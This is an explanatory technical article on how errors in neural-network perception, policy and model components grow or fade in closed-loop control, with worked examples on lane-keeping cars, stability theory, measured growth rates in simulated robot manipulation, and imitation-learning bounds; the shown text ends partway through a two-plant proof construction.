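# How errors in neural-network components accumulate in closed-loop control

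## Feedback loops that contain a neural network

In a feedback loop, two systems each take the other's output as input. Control engineers usually build such loops to hold a quantity near a target. For example, a loop can regulate the speed of a steam engine, the temperature of a room, or the position of a car in its lane. A closed loop consists of a plant, the physical or simulated system under control, and a policy, or controller, the rule that turns measurements into actions. In the standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) warn that simple causal reasoning about such loops is hard because each system influences the other, which makes the argument circular. They advise analysing the loop as a whole.

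Neural networks have been used in such loops since before the deep-learning era. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace their use in driving back to ALVINN, which mapped road images to steering commands, and to PilotNet, a later network that learned to steer a real car from recordings of human drivers.

In a feedback loop, a network's outputs affect its later inputs, which doesn't happen when a network labels a set of photographs. If a steering network makes a mistake, the car moves and the next image comes from a place where the car should not be. The network may respond to that image by correcting the mistake or by making a worse one, depending on the plant and the policy together.

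### One cycle of a lane-keeping car

*Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) describes a system that steers a simulated car using a single front-facing camera. The control loop repeats every 0.01 seconds, and at 20 metres per second the car travels 20 centimetres in that time.

The state x_t is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determine how the plant evolves from step t. Lee uses four: the car's sideways offset from the lane centre, its heading angle, and the rate of change of each. The rates are needed because two cars that are both 20 centimetres left of centre will soon be in different places if one is drifting outwards and the other is coming back.

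The cycle starts with a measurement, y_t. A neural network takes the camera image and outputs the offset and the heading, which are two of the four numbers in the state. A Kalman filter then estimates all four. It predicts the state from a model of the car and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever of the two it is set to treat as less noisy.

The policy π then computes the action u_t = π(y_t), which here is a steering angle. In this notation π includes the filter, though the notation omits the filter's memory of earlier measurements. Lee's policy plans ahead by computing the 30 steering angles that would best bring the car to the centre according to the model. It applies the first angle and plans again at the next cycle.

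Then the plant moves:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)

The function f describes the physics of the car, and w_t is any outside influence on the car. In Lee's model, w_t is the curvature of the road.

Suppose the car is 0.20 metres off centre and drifting outwards at 0.5 metres per second. One step later it is 0.205 metres off, whatever the steering angle, because steering in Lee's equations changes the car's rates of motion before its position. With Lee's vehicle parameters, an extra 0.01 radians of steering (about half a degree) changes the drift speed by 0.014 metres per second at the next step, and the offset by about a seventh of a millimetre one step after that. A single wrong command therefore has almost no effect, but problems start when the following commands repeat the mistake.

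### Where the network sits

The network in Lee's car only does perception. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in more detail. The network outputs a heading angle and a map of the lane, conventional post-processing derives the offset and the road curvature, and a separate controller steers. Errors in this network give a sound controller wrong inputs. If the controller steers 0.1 radians per metre of offset, a 5-centimetre error in the offset causes 0.005 radians of unwanted steering.

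A network can also be the policy, or part of it. In *NeuroDOB* (2025), the network receives the car's sideways and heading errors, their rates, and a conventional controller's steering command. It outputs a correction that the system adds to that command. Errors in the correction directly affect the steering, though the conventional controller stays active.

The network can also replace the dynamics function f. It takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and a planner tests actions on this learned model before applying one to the plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) is a well-known example. The network's error affects the car indirectly, because the planner chooses actions based on predictions that differ slightly from how the car actually behaves.

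Networks can model the sensor too. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train one that renders the camera image for a given state and conditions such as lighting. This network replaces the camera in the analysis of the loop, but not in the car. The replacement is needed because a real camera has no formula that a proof could use.

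Finally, a single network can perform the whole driving task. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that take camera images, navigation commands and the vehicle's own state and output the path to follow. Such models are usually called "end-to-end", a term that Guan and colleagues reasonably call overloaded. In its narrowest sense, it means a network that turns camera images into a steering angle. Many current systems described as end-to-end keep internal maps, object representations and safety filters, and the term applies to them because their designers train these parts towards the final plan. The difference matters for tracing errors, because a pure camera-to-steering network has no point at which an engineer can measure errors in interpreting the scene separately from errors in steering.

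### Kinds of error, and how each behaves over time

A neural network that estimates offset from camera images might be wrong by up to 5 centimetres. That limit doesn't fully describe the error in a feedback loop, because it leaves out how the error at one step relates to the error at the next.

Fixed approximation error arises because a trained network is normally a fixed function that matches the true relation imperfectly. The same image therefore produces the same error every time. If a shadow on one bend makes the reading 5 centimetres too large, it does so on every lap, and the average error over the 100 steps a car might spend in that shadow is still 5 centimetres.

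Random noise does less harm than a constant error because it tends to average out. If the error at each step is independently plus or minus 5 centimetres with equal probability, the average over 100 steps is typically about half a centimetre. Filters use this property. Lee's Kalman filter assumes noise that averages to zero and is independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of about 3 millimetres on the offset. To handle mismatch between the model and the car, Lee adds a disturbance that the filter treats as constant and estimates so that the controller can cancel it.

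The shadow fits neither description. Its error does not average to zero, and Lee's equations include a constant disturbance to the car's motion but no term for a constant error in the camera reading. With a steady misreading of 5 centimetres, the car would therefore settle 5 centimetres from the centre while the controller registered an offset of zero.

This is a general feature of feedback. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish a disturbance, which acts on the plant, from measurement noise, which corrupts the information the policy receives, and from model uncertainty, the mismatch between the model and the mechanism. For a linear loop with one input and one output they give two fractions:

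S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L)

L is the factor by which the plant and controller together multiply a signal on one trip round the loop. S is the share of an outside disturbance that remains in the output, and T is the share of a measurement error that gets into it, with its sign reversed. If a stable loop has L = 9 for slow signals, a slow push that would have displaced the car by 10 centimetres displaces it by 1, but a slowly varying camera error of 10 centimetres moves it by 9. S and T always add up to 1, so at any given frequency a designer who suppresses pushes more strongly also makes the car follow camera errors more closely.

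An adversary chooses perturbations to do harm and may pick a new one at every step after seeing the current state, so the errors are not guaranteed to average out or stay constant. One way to handle this is to drop probabilities altogether. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a loop with a set of admissible perturbations to the plant's motion, so that each state leads to a set of possible next states. Under this definition, the loop is safe only if every possible trajectory reaches the goal and none touches a forbidden state. A proof of safety therefore covers any adversary confined to the admissible set. However, the requirement can be very hard to meet, because it treats a very unlikely sequence of gusts the same as ordinary weather.

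Uncertainty describes what an engineer or an algorithm does not know about these errors. It is usually divided into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about the right model and can be reduced with more information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. If she is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If she gives 20 per cent as her best guess from very little data, her doubt about that figure is epistemic.

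Errors from randomness and errors from ignorance behave differently over time. Gusts of wind vary randomly from step to step, but the grip of the tyres is constant over a short drive, so a wrong guess about it is wrong in the same direction throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* describes a method that uses this difference. The method trains several networks on resampled versions of the data and, in one variant, simulates each run with a single network from start to finish, on the assumption that the true plant is one function that does not change. The spread among runs of the same network then measures randomness, and the disagreement between the networks' averages measures ignorance.

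The division between irreducible noise and reducible uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as random even though someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. More generally, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model may find structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. This probably applies to perception errors, which are often a fixed function of the image. When an engineer models them as noise, the randomness stands for everything about the image that the model leaves out.

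### Three meanings of "open loop"

The literature on learned controllers uses "open loop" for three unrelated things, sometimes on the same page.

In work on driving, "open-loop" usually describes a test in which a network receives recorded inputs and its outputs are compared with what the human driver did. Yang and colleagues contrast this with closed-loop execution, where a model's actions influence what it observes later. In the recording, the image at step 51 shows where the human's car was, regardless of what the network output at step 50. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that on the road, every scene follows from what the driver did before, including mistakes. A plainer name for the open-loop test is a component test. *Closing the Loop* uses the related term "open-loop verification" for a proof about the network in isolation, which covers a range of inputs instead of a recording. How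 far such results carry over to the closed loop is much disputed.

In control theory, "open-loop unstable" describes a plant that is unstable when no feedback acts on it. Åström and Murray call a system open loop when someone has cut the cycle. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) simulates a plant whose linear part multiplies the state by 1.05 at each step, and calls it open-loop unstable. Without feedback, a small deviation of 0.100 grows to about 0.105 in one step. The plant has this instability before any network is trained.

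In robotics the phrase describes how a policy carries out its actions. Many robot policies output a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot performs some or all of it before the policy receives a new observation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, call the number of actions performed between observations the execution horizon. With an execution horizon of 1, the policy gets a new observation before every action. Leading systems go as long as 0.5 to 1 second without one, in which time Lee's car would travel 10 to 20 metres.

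*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses "open loop" in both of the last two senses in one figure caption. The caption describes policies that execute chunks of 4 or 8 actions "in open loop", and "open loop" runs in which the control input is zero. A newcomer may not be able to tell the two apart. The meanings are independent, so all three can apply at once, as when a policy that scores well in a component test executes its actions in chunks on a plant that is unstable without feedback.

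### Norm, Lipschitz constant and horizon

A norm gives the size of a vector as a single number. The Euclidean norm of (0.3, 0.4) is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, while the maximum norm, which takes the largest absolute value among the entries, gives 0.4. The choice of norm matters for a car because its state mixes metres with radians. An offset of 0.1 metres is harmless in most lanes, but a heading error of 0.1 radians at 20 metres per second carries the car sideways at about 2 metres per second. An unweighted norm counts these two errors as equal, so anyone claiming that the error stays small needs to specify the norm.

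The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If a policy's constant is 0.1 radians per metre, two offset readings 0.2 metres apart produce steering angles at most 0.02 radians apart. For a linear map, the constant is a norm of its matrix, and Lee uses such a constant to bound how far the controller's target can shift when the estimated disturbance changes. A neural network's constant can be much larger than its typical response, because it is a worst case over all inputs. A network that responds at 0.1 radians per metre almost everywhere, but at 5 radians per metre within one narrow band of images, has a constant of 5. Lippi suggests capping the constant during training with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input.

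The horizon is the number of steps for which a system runs or is analysed. Lee's controller plans over 30 steps, which is 0.3 seconds or 6 metres of road. One minute of driving takes 6,000 steps. "Horizon" can also mean the length of the behaviour that a policy has to imitate, as Simchowitz and colleagues use it, or the period over which a safety proof holds. A guarantee for 30 steps does not cover the other 5,970 steps of that minute unless a further argument extends it.

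## How one error grows or fades over repeated steps

Suppose a closed loop runs twice from the same starting state. In the first run, the policy π chooses every action. In the second, a neural network replaces π, and its action at step t is off by a small error ε_t. The gap between the two runs, δ_t, starts at zero. Whether it stays small depends on the size of the errors and on how much each step amplifies or shrinks the existing gap.

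### The error recursion

Write x*_t for the state in the first run and x_t for the state in the second, so that δ_t = x_t − x*_t. The first run follows x*_{t+1} = f(x*_t, π(x*_t)) and the second follows x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t) + ε_t). To keep the algebra short, the policy here reads the state directly, and outside influences such as wind are the same in both runs. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and keeping only the terms proportional to δ_t and ε_t, gives

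δ_{t+1} = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) δ_t + (∂f/∂u) ε_t

This is accurate while the gap is small. The derivative ∂f/∂x describes how the next state responds to the current state when the action is fixed, ∂f/∂u describes how the next state responds to the action, and ∂π/∂x describes how the policy's action responds to the state. The plant therefore carries a gap into the next step, and the policy also reacts to the gap by changing the action. Feedback helps when the policy's reaction cancels part of what the plant carries forward.

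Call the bracket A_t and call ∂f/∂u B_t. Repeated use of the recursion gives

δ_T = B_{T−1}ε_{T−1} + A_{T−1}B_{T−2}ε_{T−2} + A_{T−1}A_{T−2}B_{T−3}ε_{T−3} + …

The gap is the sum of all past errors, each multiplied by every A that came after it. A component test measures the ε's at the recorded states. The A's depend on both the plant and the policy, and they determine how long each error lasts.

Consider a plant with a single state variable, x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, in which any deviation grows by 10 per cent per step without control. If the policy is u_t = −kx_t, where k is the feedback gain, then the loop's growth factor A_t, which multiplies a deviation in one step, is 1.1 − k. Suppose each of 50 steps adds an action error of 0.1.

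With k = 0.6 the growth factor is 0.5, so each error halves at every step and the gap settles at 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. With k = 0.1 the growth factor is 1.0, so errors don't fade and the gap reaches 5 after 50 steps. With k = 0.05 the growth factor is 1.05, so each error grows by 5% per step and the gap reaches 20.9 after 50 steps. After 100 steps, the gap is still 0.2 for k = 0.6, but it is 10 for k = 0.1 and 261 for k = 0.05.

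The errors were identical in all three loops. In the third, the oldest errors contribute most to the gap. By step 50, the first error has grown from 0.1 to 1.09, and the first 13 errors account for just over half of the gap. The policies with gains of 0.1 and 0.05 are also hard to tell apart by their actions. At a deviation of 1, their actions differ by 0.05, half the size of the error.

### Errors of one size in different patterns

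The gap also depends on how the signs of the errors vary over time. With a growth factor of 0.9 and errors of size 0.1, the gap settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0 if every error has the same sign. If the signs are random and independent, the variances of the errors add up, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − 0.81) = 0.23. If the signs alternate, each error cancels most of the one before, and the gap settles at a size of about 0.1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.05.

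The same calculation for other growth factors gives these gaps after 50 steps:

| Growth factor | Constant error | Random sign (standard deviation) | Alternating sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0 (0.1 after odd steps) |
| 1.05 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 0.51 |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1.0 |

The growth factor is negative when the policy over-corrects. With k = 2.0, the example plant overshoots to the other side at every step, and the growth factor is −0.9. A constant error then does almost no harm, while an alternating one builds up to 1.0. Whether an error pattern is harmless therefore depends on the loop. When the growth factor is 1.05, every pattern in the table is harmful, since even the alternating error leaves a gap that keeps growing.

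In a loop with growth factor 0.9, an adversary who can choose any error up to 0.1 at each step can push the gap to at most 1.0, by always using the largest error with the same sign. A network can produce the same gap by accident if its error is nearly constant, like the one from the shadow on the bend. An estimate based on independent noise would then be too low by a factor of about four. This underestimate grows as the loop gets slower to correct itself. At a growth factor of 0.99, a constant error of 0.1 eventually gives a gap of 10, while errors of the same size with random signs give 0.71.

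### When the dynamics change from step to step

In the example above, A_t was a single constant number, but in most real loops it is a matrix that changes from step to step. A robot arm responds to a push differently in free space than against a table, and the slope ∂π/∂x of a network policy differs across regions of its input space.

For a matrix that stays the same there is a simple test. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it rescales certain special directions, and if they all lie inside the unit circle (an absolute value below 1), every deviation dies out. It's tempting to apply this test separately at each step when the matrix varies. That doesn't work, and two small matrices are enough to show it:

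P = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and Q = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

The matrix P doubles a deviation's second component, moves it into first place and erases the old first component. Q doubles the first component, moves it into second place and erases the old second component. All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, and applying either one twice in a row reduces every deviation to exactly zero, because the second use erases the number that the first use doubled. Alternating them, however, can make a deviation grow. If the deviation starts as (0, 1), P turns it into (2, 0), and Q turns that into (0, 4). It grows fourfold every two steps, so after 20 steps it is about a million times its original size.

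The zeros in this example simplify it but are not essential. Zaitsev (2023), in *On the asymptotic stability of linear difference equations with time-varying coefficients*, gives a pair of matrices whose eigenvalues have absolute value 0.87 at every step, yet a typical deviation eventually grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. The eigenvalue test also fails in the other direction. A second pair has an eigenvalue of about 1.86 at every step, but deviations die out, halving every two steps when the matrices alternate. Zaitsev also shows that neither can happen with a single state variable, since a product of numbers below 1 in size never exceeds 1, so the problem does not appear in the one-variable plant. Josic and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, explain the same failure geometrically in continuous time.

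A correct test must use products of matrices. The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the highest long-run growth rate per step that any ordering of them can produce. *Polytope Lyapunov functions for stable and for stabilizable LSS* (2014) states that a system that can switch freely among the matrices is stable if and only if this number is below 1. For P and Q it is 2. The test is strict because it includes orderings that the plant might never go through.

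The Lyapunov exponent is the corresponding quantity for a single trajectory. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the largest exponent as the long-run average logarithmic growth rate of an infinitesimal deviation. Its reciprocal, the Lyapunov time, is roughly how long a prediction of the state remains useful. A constant growth factor of 1.05 per step gives an exponent of 0.049 per step and a Lyapunov time of about 20 steps.

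*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports such exponents for simulated bodies that learned to move by trial and error. The experimenters trained three policies with each of three leading methods on every task. When no policy acted, the largest exponent was zero in all the environments, so a small difference between two copies neither grew nor shrank on average. Under the learned policies, it was positive in the four most complex tasks, which involve a walking figure and a running "cheetah", and copies that started 0.0001 units apart ended up far apart. The feedback itself produced the amplification in these loops. This growth does not necessarily make the walker fall. The sum of all the exponents was negative in these tasks, which is consistent with two walkers that both stay upright but drift out of step.

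### Incremental stability and contraction

The recursion is valid only for small gaps. For gaps of any size, control theorists use a property that compares whole trajectories. Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, studied the stability of trajectories relative to one another, where the usual theory asks whether they approach some fixed attractor. A system is incrementally input-to-state stable if any two of its trajectories x and x′, with any inputs u and u′, satisfy

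|x_t − x′_t| ≤ β(|x_0 − x′_0|, t) + γ(largest |u_k − u′_k| so far)

The function β increases with the initial gap and falls to zero as t grows, so the effect of the starting state fades over time. The function γ starts at zero and increases, so a small difference in inputs can sustain only a small difference in states. If u′ is the intended action plus the network's error, this bounds the effect of the error directly.

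The idea of incremental stability is older than Angeli's paper. *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) traces it to 1963 work by Zames, who treated a control system as a map from input signals to output signals and considered the Lipschitz constant of that map. The 2010 paper also notes that incremental stability is the same as ordinary stability for linear systems. For nonlinear systems it is generally a stronger requirement, because every trajectory has to converge to every other.

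Tran, Ruffer and Kellett (2016), in *Incremental stability properties for discrete-time systems*, developed the theory for systems that move in steps. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use an exponential version that looks much like the unrolled recursion:

|x_t − x′_t| ≤ Cρ^{t−1} |x_1 − x′_1| + C Σ_{k=1}^{t−1} ρ^{t−1−k} |u_k − u′_k|

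Here ρ is below 1 and C is at least 1. The sum again runs over past errors, with Cρ^n in place of a product of n matrices. The constant C allows for growth before the decay begins. With C = 4 and ρ = 0.9, an error may briefly quadruple, and the bound takes 14 steps to fall below the error's original size. An experimenter who watched such a system for only five steps could easily conclude that it amplifies errors.

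Few machines have this property everywhere, so *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) defines it on a chosen set of states. It separately defines what it means for the loop never to leave that set. Both are needed in practice, because the bound covers a trajectory only while it stays inside the set. The paper also defines a weaker variant that adds a fixed constant to the right-hand side of the bound, so trajectories need only come within some distance of each other.

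Contraction analysis can establish this kind of stability from the derivatives. The usual reference is Lohmiller and Slotine (1998), *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems*. A system that moves in steps is contracting if, under some measure of distance that may vary with the state, every infinitesimal gap between trajectories shrinks by at least a fixed ratio at each step. A chain of nearby trajectories can join two distant ones, so if every link shrinks, the whole distance does too. Lohmiller and Slotine's *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* describes the method as converting a nonlinear stability problem into a linear one that varies with time.

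Whether a deviation shrinks at every step can depend on how distance is measured. Take the matrix [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], whose eigenvalues are both 0.5. In the ordinary Euclidean norm, one step can lengthen a deviation (p, q) by a factor of 2.1. If the norm counts q ten times as heavily, so that the length is √(p² + 100q²), every step shrinks every deviation to at most 0.61 of its previous length. Converting this bound back to the Euclidean norm introduces a constant factor C of 10. For P and Q no choice of norm helps, because a deviation that grows fourfold every two steps can't shrink steadily in any fixed norm. Finding a suitable norm for a loop that contains a network is a hard computation with its own literature.

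Contraction also limits the effect of random noise. Pham, Tabareau and Slotine bounded the mean square distance between any two trajectories of a noisy continuous-time system. The bound depends on the noise intensity and the noise-free system's contraction rate, much as the figure of 0.23 above depends on 0.1 and 0.9.

These bounds all take the size of the input errors as given, but a network's error usually depends on the system's state. Suppose the intended loop has a growth factor of 0.9, and the network's error is 0.1 on the intended path and rises by 0.15 for every unit of deviation. Then ε_t = 0.1 + 0.15δ_t, and the gap's actual growth factor is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. After 50 steps the gap is 20.9. The intended loop is incrementally stable and would have limited the gap to 1.0 if the error had stayed at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a stable expert loop does not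 guarantee a stable loop for a policy that imitates the expert.

### Measured growth rates in simulated manipulation

Theoretical work on robot policies often assumes one contraction rate for the whole task. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) set out to measure the rate state by state in twelve simulated tasks for robot arms. The tasks range from lifting a block to hanging up a tool, and four are kitchen tasks such as opening a drawer.

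At each state, Goyal added a small random error to one action and recorded how far the disturbed run moved away from an undisturbed one, usually over 24 steps. The error affected only the commanded movement of the arm's tip, and its typical size matched the policy's prediction error on demonstrations it had not trained on. For two tasks without a trained policy, Goyal used the error size from a similar task. The growth rate for each state is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the distance over the steps. A rate of 0.015 means the distance grows by a factor of about 1.015 per step.

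Goyal did this in both open loop and closed loop. In open loop, the robot replays the remaining actions unchanged, as it would in the middle of an action chunk, so the result depends on the plant and those actions. In closed loop, the policy observes the new state and plans again at every step. Some of the policies choose actions partly at random, so the disturbed and undisturbed runs used the same random numbers. Otherwise, the runs would have drifted apart even without an injected error.

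A state counts as stable or unstable only if the fitted rate would at least halve or double the error over the measuring window and the rate's sign is statistically clear. All other states go into a "deadband".

Stable states were rare. Over 24 steps in the open-loop regime, between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the states in each data set were stable, and between 3.2 and 31.3 per cent were unstable. In the closed-loop regime, each task had between 3 and 88 stable states and hundreds that were not stable. Replanning often stopped an error from clearly growing, but it rarely made the error clearly shrink. Goyal attributes this to the training data. Most of the policies had learned only from expert demonstrations, which contain little about how to recover from errors.

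Most states fell into the deadband, but a 24-step experiment with this threshold can't distinguish a loop in which errors slowly fade from one in which they slowly grow. Over 24 steps, the deadband includes per-step growth factors from about 0.97 to 1.03. With a constant error of 0.1 added at each step, a factor of 0.97 gives a gap of 2.6 after 50 steps and 3.3 after 200, while a factor of 1.03 gives gaps of 11.3 and more than 1,200.

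The share of unstable states depends heavily on window length. In demonstrations of "lift", the block-lifting task in the robomimic benchmark, 21.1 per cent of states amplified the error over 24 steps and 69.7 per cent over 8. For opening a cabinet, the figures were 3.2 and 74.4 per cent. Goyal fitted both windows to the same simulated runs, so the robot's behaviour was identical. The two runs being compared typically separate quickly during the first few steps and then stay about the same distance apart.

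Suppose a robot's deviation from its course grows steadily to 2.1 times its initial size over 8 steps and then stays there. The fitted rate over 8 steps is 0.093, above the threshold of 0.087, so the state counts as unstable. Over 24 steps the fitted rate is about 0.025, below the threshold of 0.029, so the same state falls in the deadband even though the robot is just as far off course. A percentage of "unstable states" therefore means little unless the window length is reported with it, as Goyal also says.

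The most robust finding is that clear contraction is uncommon, since the stable share stayed below 7 per cent with both windows. The rates also varied considerably between states of a single task, which counts against theories that assume one rate throughout. A predictor given only camera images and the robot's joint and gripper readings could often distinguish amplifying states from contracting ones, though it was much worse at estimating the rate itself.

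### One error and many errors

Goyal injected one error per run, so each run measured a single term of the sum in the unrolled recursion, whereas a deployed network adds a new term at every step.

The invented deviation from the earlier example grows to 2.1 times its size and then stays constant, so a single error of 0.1 never produces a gap larger than 0.21. If a network makes the same error at each of 50 steps and the effects simply add, the gap reaches about 10. If the errors have random signs instead, the gap's standard deviation is about 1.4. A test with one injected error gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't measure how successive errors relate to each other.

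The effects may also not add up. Goyal suggests that the separation levels off because the geometry of the task limits it, as when an object is already in the gripper. The same geometry might also limit the combined effect of many errors. Or each new error might start another period of fast early growth, which would make frequent short chunks worse than a few long ones. Goyal raises this second possibility and notes that the measurements can't settle it.

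Closed-loop measurements also miss any error the network makes in both the disturbed and undisturbed runs, because it cancels out when one run is subtracted from the other. In the example where ε_t = 0.1 + 0.15δ_t, the experiment would correctly find a growth factor of 1.05 but would not detect the constant 0.1. Estimating the total deviation requires both numbers, and the constant part has to come from comparing the network's actions with the intended ones at the states the network itself reaches.

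## Learned policies and the states their own errors lead them to

Many robot policies are trained by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, often a few hundred times, and a network learns to reproduce the person's action from each recorded state or image. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of recordings, which contain only the states that the person's actions led to. Once the network is in control, its own actions determine which states it encounters, and nothing in the training ensures that these match the recorded ones.

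Suppose the human teacher of a lane-keeping car never strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre. The network copies the teacher accurately within that band. A few small errors in the same direction can put the car 30 centimetres out, where the network has no examples and must extrapolate. Its errors are likely to be larger there, so the car moves further out, to places even less like the recordings. The policy itself causes this distribution shift, and roboticists call the resulting growth "compounding error". This is one reason for an error to rise with the deviation, which in the earlier one-variable example raised the growth factor from 0.9 to 1.05.

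### A bound that is quadratic in the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound for tasks with a finite set of actions, such as left, straight and right. If a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the network's action differs from the expert's in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, then the network's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

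The proof splits each run at the network's first mistake. Until then the network has taken the same actions as the expert, so it is still in states that the expert visits, and the chance of a first mistake at step t is at most the network's error rate on the expert's states at that step. In the worst case, every remaining step then has a cost of 1, for a total of at most T. The chances over all T steps add up to at most Tε, and multiplying by T gives the bound T²ε. Simchowitz and colleagues state a more general version, which multiplies the expected number of mistakes on the expert's states by the largest cost that can still follow. Setting that cost to T recovers the quadratic bound.

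With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the total cost over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. The true worst case is somewhat milder. If the first mistake leaves the car in a ditch for good, the chance of being in the ditch by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, and the expected cost over 100 steps is 37. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 and the expected cost is 4.9. Doubling that task to 200 steps raises the expected cost to 18.8, nearly four times as much, because the car has more chances to make the mistake and more steps to spend in the ditch afterward.

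### DAgger and linear growth

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to train a policy on the states it reaches. An engineer runs the current policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each state it visited, adds these examples to the training set and retrains. After enough rounds, a low error on the training set implies a low error rate on the states the policy reaches.

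If that rate is ε, the network makes εT mistakes on average over T steps. If an expert who took over after any single mistake could keep the extra cost of that mistake to at most u, the total extra cost is at most uεT. With an error rate of 0.01, 100 steps and u = 3, this bound is 3.

This guarantee has several conditions. The expert must be able to label states that the expert didn't steer into, which is awkward for a person who is watching a recording of a skid instead of driving. Some policy of the chosen type must fit all the collected examples well, including those from the poor early policies. There must be enough rounds, and the guarantee covers the best policy they produce, which may not be the last. The bound grows linearly with T only if u doesn't depend on T. In the ditch example u is about T, so the bound is quadratic again.

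### Why these results do not carry over to continuous actions

Both bounds are based on counting mistakes, which makes sense when actions come from a list. For example, a chess program that copies its teacher's move reaches exactly the same position. But a steering angle is a real number, and a network's angle will almost never exactly equal the expert's. Counted this way, the network makes a mistake at every step, so ε is 1 and the quadratic bound allows any cost.

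Simchowitz and colleagues make this precise with a small learning problem. The task is to use n exact samples to estimate an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant 1. The error can fall to about 1/n, but the expected share of points at which the estimate is not exactly right stays at 1. Rounding the actions to a finite list makes mistakes countable again, but adds a rounding error that can grow in the loop. In a newer result, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that a longer horizon need not hurt imitation, but this too depends on matching the expert's choices exactly with high probability.

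With continuous actions, then, the size of each error matters, and so does what the loop does with it.

### Exponential growth on a stable plant

Simchowitz and colleagues asked whether small errors on the expert's states are enough when the plant and the expert are as well behaved as anyone could ask. Their assumptions are these:

- The plant and the expert are deterministic, smooth and Lipschitz, with fixed constants.
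- The plant is exponentially incrementally stable without feedback, and also with the expert in control, so the effect of any perturbation dies out in both cases.
- The learning algorithm receives n noise-free recordings of T steps. It doesn't know the plant's dynamics, and it can't try out actions or consult the expert again.
- The policy it returns is "simple". The action depends only on the current state, its average is a smooth and Lipschitz function of that state, and any added randomness has the same distribution everywhere.

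An ordinary smooth network trained to minimise squared error returns a policy of this type.

Under these assumptions there is a family of problems on which some algorithm achieves an error of order ε_n on the expert's states, where ε_n shrinks as a power of the number of recordings. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family has an expected extra cost in the loop of at least a constant times

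min{1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's average action, and M limits how sharply that average action can bend. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, but the second term eventually caps the growth. The theorem places conditions only on the finished policy, so it covers every way of training on the recordings, including reinforcement learning that uses the true costs.

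If the plant is unstable without feedback, the factor becomes 2^T and the result applies to all policies, not just simple ones, including abrupt, random and history-dependent policies. This second theorem requires a state with enough dimensions, at least 43 for 100 steps.

### Two plants with identical recordings

The proof rests on a pair of plants with two state variables, p and q. With the construction's parameter set to 1/4, they are:

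| | Next p | Next q | Expert's action on p | Expert's action on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 1.25p + 0.375q + u_p | −0.375p + 0.5q + u_q | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.375p |
| Plant 2 | −0.9375p + 0.375q + u_p | 0.5q + u_q | 0.9375p − 0.375q | 0 |

Both plants are stable without control input. Plant 1 is stable even though p is multiplied by 1.25, because a large p pushes q down, which then pulls p back. Both its eigenvalues are 0.875.

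Each expert cancels everything that feeds into p, so p becomes zero after one step. In a recording that starts at p = 0, p stays at zero, q halves at every step, and the expert applies −0.375q to p and nothing to q. These numbers are the same for both plants, so the recordings don't show which plant is the real one.

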